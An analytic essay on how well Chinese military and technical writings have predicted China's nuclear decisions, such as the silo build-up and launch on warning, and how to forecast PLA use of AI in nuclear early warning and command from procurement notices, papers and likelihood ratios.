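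In 2019 Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, told an international conference that launching on warning would be incompatible with no first use. China was working towards launch on warning at the time. According to Zhao, Fu apparently did not know this. He may also have known and wanted to reassure foreigners. Either way, a military textbook published six years earlier was a better guide than Fu, who was the most senior speaker but whose ministry does not run the missiles.

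### The size of the force

The same textbook was wrong about the number of weapons. It predicted growing outside pressure on China to limit its nuclear force as other countries reduced theirs. Kulacki thought this expectation might explain why the textbook called for early warning and faster launches instead of many more missiles. Other Chinese analysts at the time also said any increase would be modest.

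Foreign scholars who read Chinese writings carefully came to similar conclusions. In a 2015 article in *International Security*, Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel used Chinese texts and interviews with Chinese experts to argue that China would probably keep its strategy of assured retaliation. They expected it to expand its arsenal modestly and leave some ambiguity about no first use, partly to avoid an arms race. In 2017 Chinese nuclear weapons experts told Kulacki that building a much larger force would take a lot of time and effort. They said China would have to make more plutonium and might have to resume nuclear testing, and that the diplomatic consequences would be an even greater drawback.

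In the summer of 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three fields of missile silos under construction in the deserts of northern and western China. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, puts the total at about 320 silos and estimates that the arsenal has more than doubled from about 290 warheads in 2019. Cunningham and Fravel correctly predicted that China would keep its no-first-use pledge, but they underestimated the expansion, which is large even if many silos stay empty. Cunningham has since argued that China has changed only how it pursues the same goals.

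Pessimistic readers of Chinese sources have also been wrong. Phillip Karber's students at Georgetown University translated many Chinese documents about the missile force's tunnels, and in 2011 he suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads. Arms Control Wonk's *Counting China's bombs*, a collection of articles on past estimates, calls this figure a myth. Fifteen years later, China still has far fewer warheads than that.

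Zhang's research suggests why the experts Cunningham and Fravel interviewed did not foresee the build-up. He concludes that China's leaders set its scale during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, at about the time Cunningham and Fravel's article appeared. The experts may have described past policy accurately without knowing that it was about to change. Zhao writes that Beijing excludes many of its own nuclear policy experts from internal deliberations.

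Official texts disclosed the new force even later than foreign researchers did. If Zhang's dates are right, researchers found the silos about five years after the decision. China then did not say what was in them for another five years, according to *Nakon godina nagađanja Kina prvi put priznala što drži u silosima* (2026), a report in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list. Even the November 2025 white paper on arms control did not acknowledge the build-up, as Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* noted.

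One text, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, did contain a possible hint. According to the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, it dropped some references to limits on China's nuclear forces that were in the 2017 edition. Both editions came from China's National Defense University, so they are fairly comparable. But the institute published its comparison in January 2022, after the discovery of the silos. A reader could have noticed the change in 2020, although construction had probably begun by then.

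### Why China expanded its arsenal

Analysts still disagree about what caused the build-up, and the answer affects which Chinese writings would have been worth reading in 2015.

In Zhang's view, the size of China's nuclear force has always depended on which country its leaders see as the main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. It had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. In the years after 2011, Chinese leaders began to regard the United States as the greatest threat, and a force built to reach Moscow was no longer enough. American missile defences and weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground made the problem worse.

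If Zhang is right, forecasters should have paid more attention to what Chinese authors wrote about threats than to what they wrote about force size. The 2013 textbook names the United States as China's main nuclear adversary and describes American missile defences and plans for rapid conventional strikes as growing dangers, which is close to Zhang's explanation for the build-up. It does not predict that China would respond by building so many missiles.

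A weakness of this approach is that Chinese experts had long worried about the same American weapons. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2021) notes that for decades these worries led experts to recommend gradual modernisation, while political leaders had other priorities. Forecasts based on writings about threats would therefore have produced many false alarms. Zhang can explain the timing only by the change of adversary, which is easier to recognise now than it would have been in 2012.

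Others think China has broken with its old strategy. Some US officials believe it wants as many nuclear weapons as the United States, or the ability to fight a limited nuclear war. Goldstein (2022) takes a milder view in *Raising the minimum*, calling the build-up a significant recalibration of minimum deterrence, the policy of having just enough weapons to deter an attack. Zhao (2024), in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, questions whether China is still committed to its traditionally limited goals.

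In Zhao's account, China's arsenal was small mostly because the country was poor and its leaders had other priorities. The PLA had wanted faster and more varied nuclear forces since the 1980s, and Xi removed the obstacles. Xi believes that a stronger arsenal will improve China's position and stabilise relations with Washington, but few people in China have been free to examine that belief. If Zhao is right, PLA writings are useful for identifying what a more willing leader might approve, while civilian articles about restraint are of little use for predicting what will happen.

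The two accounts overlap more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the leader's judgement is decisive, and neither shows that anyone could have predicted 320 silos from openly published Chinese texts. Zhang's article draws on Chinese sources that Western scholars have seldom used, so it would help to know when each appeared. Earlier analysts missed evidence if any of these sources were available before 2020 and discussed a larger force. If they all appeared later, they help explain the decision but could not have helped anyone forecast it.

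Zhang's earlier work illustrates how hard it was to predict China's nuclear decisions. In an article written when he estimated the arsenal at about 170 warheads, Zhang found no convincing evidence that China had expanded it significantly. That may well have been correct at the time, but it described the existing force, and readers who took it as a forecast would have been wrong.

### Counting articles on anti-satellite weapons

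Forecasters who can't rely on what the texts say might hope to learn from how many there are. Kulacki (2009) tested this for anti-satellite weapons in *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Technology in Chinese Open-Source Publications*, searching the full text of Chinese journals on CNKI for *fanweixing* ("anti-satellite"). The search found 1,486 articles from 1971 to 2007, by 957 lead authors in 292 journals. A study for a US congressional commission had used 20 articles and three books, a list its author had called exhaustive.

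About half of the articles Kulacki examined reviewed other publications and events, and drew most of their information from foreign sources. Another 29 per cent contained original analysis, 16 per cent were polemics, and only 6 per cent were technical studies. American analysts had often missed these differences. More than a dozen of their works cited an essay by a junior officer, Wang Hucheng, as evidence of Chinese thinking about US weaknesses in space, although all the essay's specific information about those weaknesses came from American sources.

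China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007. Chinese colleagues told Kulacki that the programme behind the test had begun in the mid-1980s, probably in response to President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan. The number of articles per decade can be compared with that date:

| Period | All articles found | Articles in the three leading aerospace journals |
|---|---|---|
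| 1970s | 13 or 14 | Not given separately |
| 1980s | 198 | 129 |
| 1990s | 328 | 76 |
| 2000–2007 | 780 | A modest increase |

These figures add up to about 1,320, and Kulacki does not account for the other 160 or so. The pattern still shows how counting articles can mislead. The total rose by about two-thirds in the 1990s, which led some American analysts to conclude that the Gulf War had prompted China's interest in these weapons. But by 1991 the programme was already five or six years old. Most of the new articles came from science magazines and military publications written for general readers, who had seen the war on television.

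An analyst who counted only the expert journals would have made the opposite mistake. The number of articles in them fell by 41 per cent in the 1990s, while the programme was under way. Adding three new aerospace journals brings the decade's total to 105, still below the 129 of the 1980s. Kulacki does not know why the number fell but suggests that engineers may have moved to China's crewed space programme or to commercial launches. Secrecy could also have reduced the number, though his data can't show that.

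The increase after 2000 also has an ordinary explanation, since China had more graduate students, more journals and more articles of every kind. Many engineers mentioned anti-satellite weapons only in their first paragraph. After talking with more than fifty students and scholars, Kulacki concluded that these engineers were probably trying to win military funding. Chinese authors who mention AI or nuclear deterrence in a grant-funded paper have similar incentives.

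Dismissing the literature would also have been a mistake. According to a paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, apparently written before the 2007 test, Chinese officials said that such publications did not show that the government was pursuing anti-satellite weapons. The government did have an anti-satellite programme, although the publications may not have shown it. The dates in Kulacki's study come from interviews, so the comparison between the articles and the programme is only as reliable as his colleagues' memories.

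Individual technical articles were more useful than the totals. In October 2004 an engineer at the Shanghai Institute of Satellite Engineering recommended that China start with three experimental satellites to track foreign warships, and add equipment for detecting electronic signals. In March 2010 China launched Yaogan 9, a group of three satellites that foreign analysts generally believe is meant to track foreign warships. The article was useful because its author worked at an institute that designs satellites and proposed something specific enough to check, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the government followed the proposal.

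### How the predictions turned out

| Writings | What analysts inferred | What China did | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategists' articles that Johnston read, to 1995 | The PLA wanted a force for limited nuclear war | Kept a small force, then added some of the capabilities | 20 to 30 years | Direction partly right, no guide to timing |
| 2004 missile force textbook and the wider debate | The no first use pledge was weakening | Kept the pledge | No change in over 20 years | Wrong on policy, untested in war |
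| April 2013 white paper | Acton: the pledge might be changing | Repeated the pledge | Six days | Wrong |
| 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*, on early launch | Kulacki: the military might seek high alert | Began to build the capability | Up to 11 years | Direction right |
| Texts and interviews used by Cunningham and Fravel, 2015 | Modest growth, with the strategy unchanged | Kept the pledge but more than doubled the arsenal | Six years until the silos came to light | Right on the pledge, wrong on scale |
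| Chinese expert writing before 2021 | Gradual modernisation | Built about 320 silos | About five years from decision to discovery | Missed |
| Number of anti-satellite articles | Interest began after the Gulf War | Started a programme in the mid-1980s | About 20 years from start to test | Wrong on timing |

The writings were most useful for identifying options the PLA was studying and the terms it used for them. By 2014, a reader of Chinese could have known that military strategists thought China could launch before incoming missiles hit and still comply with its no-first-use policy. Soon afterwards, the same reader could have found the Rocket Force papers by searching for the Chinese term for "early warning counterstrike". The texts did not include a date, a number of missiles or when Xi made his decision.

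The 2013 passage removed an objection to a faster posture by arguing that the posture was consistent with an existing promise. Forecasters could look for a similar argument about AI, such as a PLA doctrinal text arguing that a particular use of AI is consistent with human control of nuclear weapons. Such a text would not show that China had decided to adopt that use, but it would deserve more weight than a large number of articles about what American AI might do.

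This table cannot support a reliable success rate. A generous count would treat Johnston, the 2013 passage, and Cunningham and Fravel as successes, giving three out of six nuclear cases. Even if the cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12 to 88 per cent. They are not independent, because the results of two of them depend on the silos. The score also depends on the deadline, as Johnston's case shows.

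The cases are also unrepresentative. Analysts remember the 2013 passage because China later developed early warning, and Acton's article because so many people disputed it. Hardly anyone goes back to a textbook to list the proposals that China never adopted. A fairer test would take every recommendation and expectation in the nuclear chapter of the 2013 edition and check whether each had been adopted or had come true ten years later. The people checking should not choose which passages to include, since they already know about the silos.

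## Checking the writings against evidence of what is being built

Contracts, construction and missile tests can show some of what Chinese writings leave out about what the PLA will get and when. For AI, this evidence usually confirms only the equipment the software would serve, such as a radar, and forecasters have to infer the rest.

### What each kind of evidence can confirm

A patent shows that someone claims to have solved a problem. Like an engineering paper, it does not prove that the PLA uses the method, and an organisation's patents may not match what the PLA buys from it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds patents on algorithms for air combat and groups of drones. The two PLA contracts it describes with the institute are for processing audio and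 for recognising magnetic anomalies, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field that can reveal a submarine.

Procurement notices come from the buyer, so they are better evidence of what the PLA wants. A request for proposals describes a need, and an award notice names the winning supplier. Neither shows whether the supplier delivered something that works. Published notices also leave out classified purchases, which presumably include most purchases for nuclear forces.

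Satellite images can confirm that a silo or radar station exists and roughly when building began, but not that it works. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), corruption contributed to faults such as malfunctioning lids on missile silos. A silo count based on satellite images would have included those with faulty lids.

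Missile tests show more about performance. In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an unarmed DF-31B about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, the first time since 1980 that China had sent an intercontinental missile there. That December the PLA launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. The U.S. Department of Defense takes this as a sign that the PLA can fire silo-based missiles as fast as early warning counterstrike requires. But crews in an exercise can prepare in advance, and a launch does not show whether software helped anyone decide to order it.

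A parade shows that a state has a weapon, or a convincing model of one, and wants others to see it. At its September 2025 parade, China displayed the DF-61, an intercontinental missile pictured in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. China also displayed underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spectators could not tell how much these aircraft can do on their own.

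Reorganisations are hard to interpret, even when they are easy to see. The Information Support Force, the PLA's newest support force, runs the PLA's networks and provides communications for all the services. It may or may not handle nuclear communications. In 2023 China replaced senior Rocket Force officers with officers from the navy and air force. Corruption investigations into the old commanders are a simpler explanation for this than preparation for a new nuclear doctrine, which a forecaster might have seen in it.

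US government reports rest largely on unpublished intelligence, and their forecasts can be too low as well as too high. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's nuclear stockpile to double from the low 200s within a decade, but by 2024 it had reached the low 600s. *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2025), published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, called the Pentagon's 2025 report rushed and outdated. Beijing has an interest in discrediting the report, but the complaint about age is partly fair because much of the data stops in late 2024 or early 2025, as an article in War on the Rocks points out.

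### What the PLA buys

McFaul and colleagues, who work at CSET, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the study examines the 338 that won at least two. The organisations that won the most contracts were long-established defence suppliers. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars among other things, won 90, more than any other state-owned firm. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that report no state ownership. Together these companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms or the research institutions did. Two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010.

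Most of the sums are small. About three-quarters of the notices give a price, and these total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That could pay for a prototype or a piece of software, but not for a national early warning system. The number of notices between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, not the 16 per cent the study gives. Notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing, so the full years cannot be compared.

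Some of the contracts may involve little AI, because the researchers' definition covers data collection and any hardware that might run AI, and the words they searched for in project titles include "server" and "data". They also had a language model judge each notice, and a person decided when the model and the keyword search disagreed.

None of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe is for nuclear weapons, nuclear command or missile warning. They describe the Rocket Force as a buyer of the TB-001, a combat drone that it has used for reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. Such reconnaissance is at least as useful for the force's conventional missiles as for its nuclear ones. Twenty-seven of the suppliers are headquartered in Sichuan, a province where China develops nuclear weapons, but their location does not show what they sell.

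Several contract titles use the character 某, "a certain", to conceal what the contract is for. For example, a Nanjing institute that specialises in command systems won $5.1 million to build "a certain" big data system. iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, won a contract for 某辅助决策系统, "a certain decision-support system". The buyer could be a nuclear headquarters or a supply depot. The absence of openly nuclear contracts should therefore hardly change a forecast, since we would expect it whether or not the PLA was buying AI for NC3.

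Requests for proposals often describe the product in more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of them from the same two years, including requests for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, combine readings from different sensors, and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

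Other requests were for software to predict political tensions and unrest from news, social media and business data. Such software may affect nuclear decisions even if it isn't connected to the nuclear network. Commanders would probably be quicker to believe a missile alarm after a week of computer-generated warnings that an adversary was preparing for war.

The requests are no longer online. Because the documents are sensitive, Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually, so anyone who wants to check a translation has to ask Probasco and colleagues. This is a limitation because some of the Chinese terms are ambiguous. 目标 can mean a target for a weapon or an object that a sensor has detected, so a request for "target detection" in space may be unrelated to shooting at satellites.

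### Ninety seconds to detect a launch

Hardware evidence is strongest for early warning. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that China probably launched two more early warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They stay above the same part of the Earth and probably carry infrared sensors. The satellites can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground-based radars can then probably confirm the detection from thousands of kilometres away.

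If the three to four minutes also start at launch, about 26 minutes of a 30-minute flight remain for the radars to confirm the attack, the leadership to decide and the crews to fire. A missile fired from a submarine closer to China would leave less time.

The Pentagon's 90 seconds is how long Chinese satellites take to detect a launch, while the 90 seconds in the Academy of Military Science researchers' estimate is how long the United States might need to make a nuclear decision with the help of AI. Neither figure supports the other, and a database that records only "90 seconds, nuclear, China" will not distinguish them.

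The word "reportedly" suggests that the Pentagon is repeating a figure from another source, which it does not name. *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) omits "reportedly" when it lists the figure among the most significant disclosures, but includes the word later in the article. If the original source is a Chinese newspaper or journal, the figure does not independently confirm what Chinese authors write.

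The Pentagon's passage on early warning does not mention AI, and fast detection does not require it. American satellites were already detecting launches by their heat in the 1970s. The official name of China's early-warning satellites, Tongxun Jishu Shiyan ("communications technology test"), does not show whether they use AI either.

### Papers on false alarms

Chinese engineers have written about false alarms, the main danger of such a system. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study by Richter and Tom for China Brief, cites six technical papers on false alarms or on recognising ballistic missiles. In 2019 researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy examined which sources of radiation can cause false alarms in an infrared warning satellite. A 2020 review by much the same group compared ways to suppress them. In 2021 three other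 researchers proposed checking several successive scans. Their software predicts where a real object should appear next and looks for it there, which helps because random noise rarely follows a plausible path.

The other three papers are about combining data from several sensors to recognise a missile. Two of them, from 2017 and 2018, use a neural network. The third comes from authors in two PLA units linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang.

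China has been launching the type of satellite studied in the 2019 and 2020 papers, and the authors work at a military academy for early warning. Without the launches, the papers could be academic exercises. The papers show that people in the PLA know about false alarms and have considered particular remedies, which photographs of radars could not show. An earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2018, found that authors were mainly concerned with the opposite error, missing a real attack. Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that China is developing software to filter out false alarms in a real warning system.

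It does not show that the software uses AI. Judging by its title, the 2019 paper is about the physics of radiation, and the methods in the 2020 review may be conventional. The six papers also probably come from only four groups, because the 2019 and 2020 papers share four authors, and the two neural network papers share two authors and the name of their model.

Richter and Tom go further and conclude that China probably lacks "dual phenomenology", the American requirement that two physically different sensors, usually a satellite and a radar, confirm an attack before the United States retaliates. Suppose each system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. A program that merges their data into a single score loses some of this protection, because one very strong false signal might raise the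 score by itself, and the commander might see only the score.

Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker. They cite the interest in merging data, the shortage of proposals for political safeguards, and a Rocket Force research official who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. But, as with escalation, a topic's absence from engineering papers is weak evidence, and the rules for ordering a launch are surely secret. Software can also merge the data and still display each sensor's reading separately. China already has both types of sensor that a two-sensor rule would need. Richter and Tom themselves say that this is difficult to judge with high confidence, so forecasters should treat the lack of a safeguard as a possibility to watch.

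### SIPRI's list of systems

In the summary of the February 2026 SIPRI survey, Saalman writes that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance and decision making into several named weapons and sensors. The underlying chapter is more cautious. It covers systems "with the strongest potential for AI integration" and often describes what AI could or would do for them, so anyone who cites only the summary will overstate the evidence.

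According to the chapter, for example, the DF-26 missile needs precision to hit moving ships, and AI pattern recognition "would" improve that precision. The footnote cites a general reference page on the missile. The chapter gives a sensible reason why China might want AI in the DF-26, but it does not report that China has put it there. The conventional version is also more likely than the nuclear one to be used against ships.

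The entry on hypersonic glide vehicles relies partly on a 2022 newspaper report that the Air Force Early Warning Academy had worked on AI to predict the course of such weapons. Such software is for tracking a glider, presumably an enemy's, not steering one. The report is therefore better evidence about early warning, and it fits well with the false-alarm papers from the same academy.

Saalman writes that an AI-powered Chinese satellite tracked the US aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of another satellite's images of a US naval base. The footnote for both is an *Asia Times* article from April 2022, which cannot have reported either. The events may well have happened, but a forecaster would need to find another source before using them. Saalman also cites this article for the claim that AI on the Jilin-1 satellite identifies small objects with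 95 per cent precision. Precision normally means the share of identifications that were correct, so the figure does not show how many objects the satellite missed.

Contracts are the strongest evidence on the list. In November 2020, for example, the PLA's Strategic Support Force reportedly ordered an AI-based platform for cyber threat sensing and early warning from a company called EverSec, though this means warning of hacking rather than of missile launches. Most of the contracts come from one 2021 CSET study, so they are neither recent nor independent of one another.

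Few of the systems are purely nuclear. The clearest cases are the JL-2 and JL-3 submarine missiles, but Saalman notes that they do not feature in China's discussions of AI. The DF-26 is dual-capable. The H-6N bomber can carry a nuclear-capable missile, but the chapter suggests only that it "may have some level of AI inclusion". Saalman calls the intercontinental DF-27 a prime candidate for AI, while Erickson notes that the Pentagon now lists it as a conventional missile with an anti-ship version. The drones, robot boats and satellites on the list could find or threaten nuclear forces without being part of China's own. The evidence of AI is generally strongest for these supporting systems and weakest for the missiles that carry only nuclear warheads.

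The table below lists the writings and the other evidence for each of the six uses. "Independently observed" means the evidence does not depend on the people who wrote the articles, although some of it comes from the PLA's own notices.

| Possible use of AI | What Chinese authors write | What is independently observed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting early warning data | Neural networks could combine sensor data; other methods could suppress false alarms | Infrared satellites and large radars, according to the U.S. Department of Defense | Whether the system uses AI, and whether two sensors must agree |
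| Decision support | AI should assist commanders, and humans should decide | PLA requests and contracts for decision-support software, none openly nuclear | Whether the Central Military Commission uses any of it for nuclear decisions |
| Guidance and penetrating defences | AI could help missiles resist jamming and avoid interceptors | Missile tests, and requests for software that separates targets from clutter | Whether any nuclear-armed missile carries such software |
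| Protecting or hunting launchers and submarines | American AI threatens China's launchers and submarines | Requests for sonar recognition and a contract on magnetic anomalies | Whether China can find US missile submarines, and whether it uses AI to hide its own forces |
| Cyber defence | Attacks could paralyse nuclear command; networks should repair themselves | Requests for intrusion detection, and the reported EverSec contract | Whether these tools protect nuclear networks |
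| Delegated launch authority | Humans should make the final decision, though one text discusses more autonomous launchers | Nothing | Whether China has secret plans for a case in which its leaders are dead or out of contact |

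## Turning the evidence into a forecast with probabilities

The evidence for AI in China's early warning system is stronger than the evidence for delegated launch authority, but that comparison doesn't show how likely either is. Giving each a probability states how likely it is and lets others check the forecaster's accuracy later. Secrecy makes this difficult because nobody can check a forecast about Chinese nuclear software until someone publishes the relevant facts.

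### Writing a question that someone can settle

"Will China automate its deterrent?" is too vague to forecast. Sorting radar signals and firing missiles without a human order are both automation, so two forecasters who agree on every fact could answer 90 per cent and 1 per cent. The question also has no deadline, so the answer can never be a final "no", and it doesn't specify who would judge the answer. Nouwens (2025) points out in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, so waiting for the facts to become obvious won't help.

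A usable forecasting question names the AI use, the date and the public source that will decide the answer, so that people who disagree about China can still agree on where to look it up. For example, will an edition of the Pentagon's annual report on China's military published by 31 December 2030 state that China uses machine learning on early warning data?

The question also needs rules for near misses like those in the 2025 edition. The U.S. Department of Defense qualifies many of its statements with "probably" or "likely", so the rules should specify whether "probably uses" counts as a yes. It writes that the PLA is "almost certainly working to" add AI to its wargames, which describes development and should not count as use. It mentions "automated detection and tracking" by satellites that follow US and allied forces, but automation need not involve machine learning. It also uses "early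 warning" to describe radar aircraft, so the question should specify warning of missile attack. The preface already calls the department the Department of War, so the rules should allow for a change of name.

The Pentagon's report, which would settle the forecast, may stop being published. Under the law as it stood in August 2025, the requirement to publish it was due to end on 31 January 2027. In August 2025 a Minnesota congressman, Finstad (2025), proposed extending the requirement to 2030 in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a defence bill that would extend it to 2032. But in July a motion to bring the bill to the Senate floor failed because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

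The Pentagon could continue to publish the report without a legal requirement, but careful forecasters would name a second source in the question in case it stops. One candidate is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. It covers both AI and weapms of mass destruction, but it deals with the whole world and mainly with threats over the next year, so it has less room for details about Chinese radar software. Switching to it would lower the probability of a yes even if nothing had changed in China. Forecasters could instead agree to cancel the question if the Pentagon's report ends.

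### The delay between an event and its publication

Some events become public within weeks, while others take about a year. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, and Kristensen and colleagues described the test in an article that same month. But the Pentagon did not report the PLA's rapid missile launches of December 2024 until 23 December 2025. Erickson (2025) lists those launches among the findings that the Pentagon's report revealed or authoritatively confirmed for the first time. If a forecasting question had asked whether the Pentagon would report such an exercise by June 2025, the answer would have been no, even though the exercise had taken place six months earlier.

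Software is harder to observe than a missile launch, so the reporting delay could be much longer. US agencies might also know that China is using the software but keep quiet to protect their intelligence sources. A forecast therefore needs two probabilities, one that China acts and one that the chosen source reports it before the deadline. If the delay is about a year, a question with a deadline of December 2030 in effect covers what China does by the end of 2029. A "no" in 2030 would be only weak evidence that China had not adopted the software. If the Pentagon reported adoption, the question would resolve as "yes" even if the report was mistaken.

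### How much a text should change a forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a text supports a forecast. It is the probability that the text would exist if the programme exists, divided by the probability that it would exist if there were no programme. A ratio of 1 means the text should not change the forecast, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the programme does not exist.

The calculation is easiest with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean three chances in favour for every one against, or 75 per cent. The rule is:

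new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster wants to know whether China has a programme to use machine learning on early warning data, and starts at even odds, or 50 per cent. The forecaster then finds an engineering paper on using a neural network to tell warheads from decoys. Such a paper would have perhaps a 40 per cent chance of appearing if the programme existed, and a 20 per cent chance if it did not, because professors and students also choose such subjects for their own reasons. That makes the paper twice as likely if the programme exists, so the odds become 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

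Four more papers turn up. If the forecaster treats all five as independent and gives each a ratio of 2, the joint ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The odds would then be 32 to 1 in favour of the programme, a probability of about 97 per cent.

But all five papers come from one institute and one grant. A group that has the money and the data will often write several papers whether or not the military has a programme. Suppose that, after the first paper, the chance of the other four was 75 per cent with a programme and 50 per cent without one. Those four then have a combined ratio of only 1.5, and all five have a ratio of 2 × 1.5 = 3. This makes the probability of a programme 75 per cent.

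| Evidence (invented) | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One paper | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Five papers, treated as independent | 32 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Five papers, allowing for their shared institute and funding | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Treating the papers as independent reduces the estimated chance that there is no programme from 25 per cent to 3 per cent. A forecaster could easily make this mistake with the Rocket Force University of Engineering's four papers on early warning counterstrike, which all seem to share a co-author.

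The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. From a starting probability of 10 per cent, the same five papers would raise the forecast only to 25 per cent. The past record is a reasonable source for the starting probability. Because Chinese military writings have been a better guide to direction than to timing, that probability should be lower for a near deadline than for a distant one.

The ratios are guesses too, so it helps to try several. If the joint ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6, the probability in this example ranges from 60 to 86 per cent. If that range is too wide to be useful, the forecaster needs better evidence, because a more exact calculation would not narrow it.

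People often estimate only the first half of the ratio, which is how well a text fits the programme they suspect. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, for example, does not mention military uses of AI. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, asks whether official silence about AI in NC3 comes from lack of attention or deliberate ambiguity. The plan's silence is consistent with a secret programme, but the ratio is close to 1 because a plan for governing civilian AI would probably leave out nuclear command even if no such programme existed.

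The 75 per cent in the example is the probability that a programme exists. Answering the question about the Pentagon's report takes two more probabilities. Suppose an existing programme has a 40 per cent chance of being in service by the end of 2029 and, if it is, the Pentagon has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it by the end of 2030. The probability of a yes is then 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 9 per cent. A forecaster can therefore believe that China probably has a programme and still expect the Pentagon's report not to mention it.

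### What articles about American AI can predict

Most Chinese writing on the subject concerns American systems, and it is better evidence of how China will react to them than of whether it will adopt the same technology. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, describes an earlier reaction. China, with its small arsenal, once relied on "quantitative ambiguity", hiding how many weapons it had so that an attacker could not be sure of destroying them all. As American detection improved, this was no longer enough, so China developed missiles for submarines and mobile launchers, a response that did not require copying American sensors.

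Suppose a Chinese article warns that American AI can track mobile launchers. The chance of seeing such an article might be 60 per cent if China is about to move its launchers more often, build decoys or improve its early warning, and 30 per cent if it is not, a ratio of 2. The chance might be 50 per cent if China is about to build the same kind of tracking system and 45 per cent if it is not, a ratio of 1.1. If both forecasts start at 50 per cent, the article would raise the forecast of defensive measures to 67 per cent but the forecast of a Chinese tracking system only to 52 per cent.

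The second ratio is low because Chinese journals would probably publish many such articles anyway. The Brookings essay says that security experts in both countries are highly sensitive to changes in the other side's technology and less so to changes in their own.

But fear can also lead to imitation. An earlier CSET study of 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020 found that authors often cited the American lead in AI as a reason for China to speed up its research and investment. They also tended to overestimate American military AI, a tendency the study compares to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. That gap did not exist, but the United States responded to it partly by building more missiles. The ratio for imitation should therefore be somewhat above 1, and higher when the author proposes copying a particular system instead of just describing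 it.

Some reactions would themselves use AI, for example to process warning data so that China could launch faster, as China Brief notes. An article about the American threat can therefore support a forecast of AI in early warning, but only indirectly, because China would first have to choose faster retaliation over better hiding places, and then machine learning over conventional software.

### Signals, slogans and the analyst's own expectations

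Beijing has reasons to hide some capabilities and exaggerate others, and an article about nuclear AI could serve either purpose. China says its TJS-3 satellite tests communications technology, but the satellite has approached other countries' spacecraft several times, and the U.S. Department of Defense suspects that China has disguised its mission. The department also accuses China of using accounts that posed as Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's capabilities during exercises in 2024.

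Deliberate signalling is likely when several outlets use the same phrases within a few days, especially before a summit, or when the English version of an article is more reassuring than the Chinese one. Deception is harder to spot, but a claimed capability without test data is one warning sign. The forecaster should count coordinated articles as a single text, then estimate how likely Beijing would be to publish the claim if it were false. A government that had secretly delegated launch authority to a machine would have at least as much reason to promise human control as one that had not, so the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A missile test is more expensive than a promise and harder to fake. But the forecaster should not treat denials as confirmation, because then every text would support the forecast.

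Career incentives also affect how Chinese authors describe their work. Intelligentization is one of Xi's top priorities, as Wang and colleagues note, so an engineer who wants a grant or a promotion has a reason to use the word for work that would have gone ahead anyway. In such papers the slogan tends to appear in the title, abstract and final paragraph, while the methods section describes an ordinary algorithm. Analysts can adjust for this by crossing out the sentences with slogans and judging only what remains. Comparing the paper with the same author's work from before the term became fashionable will also show whether the research has changed or only how it is described.

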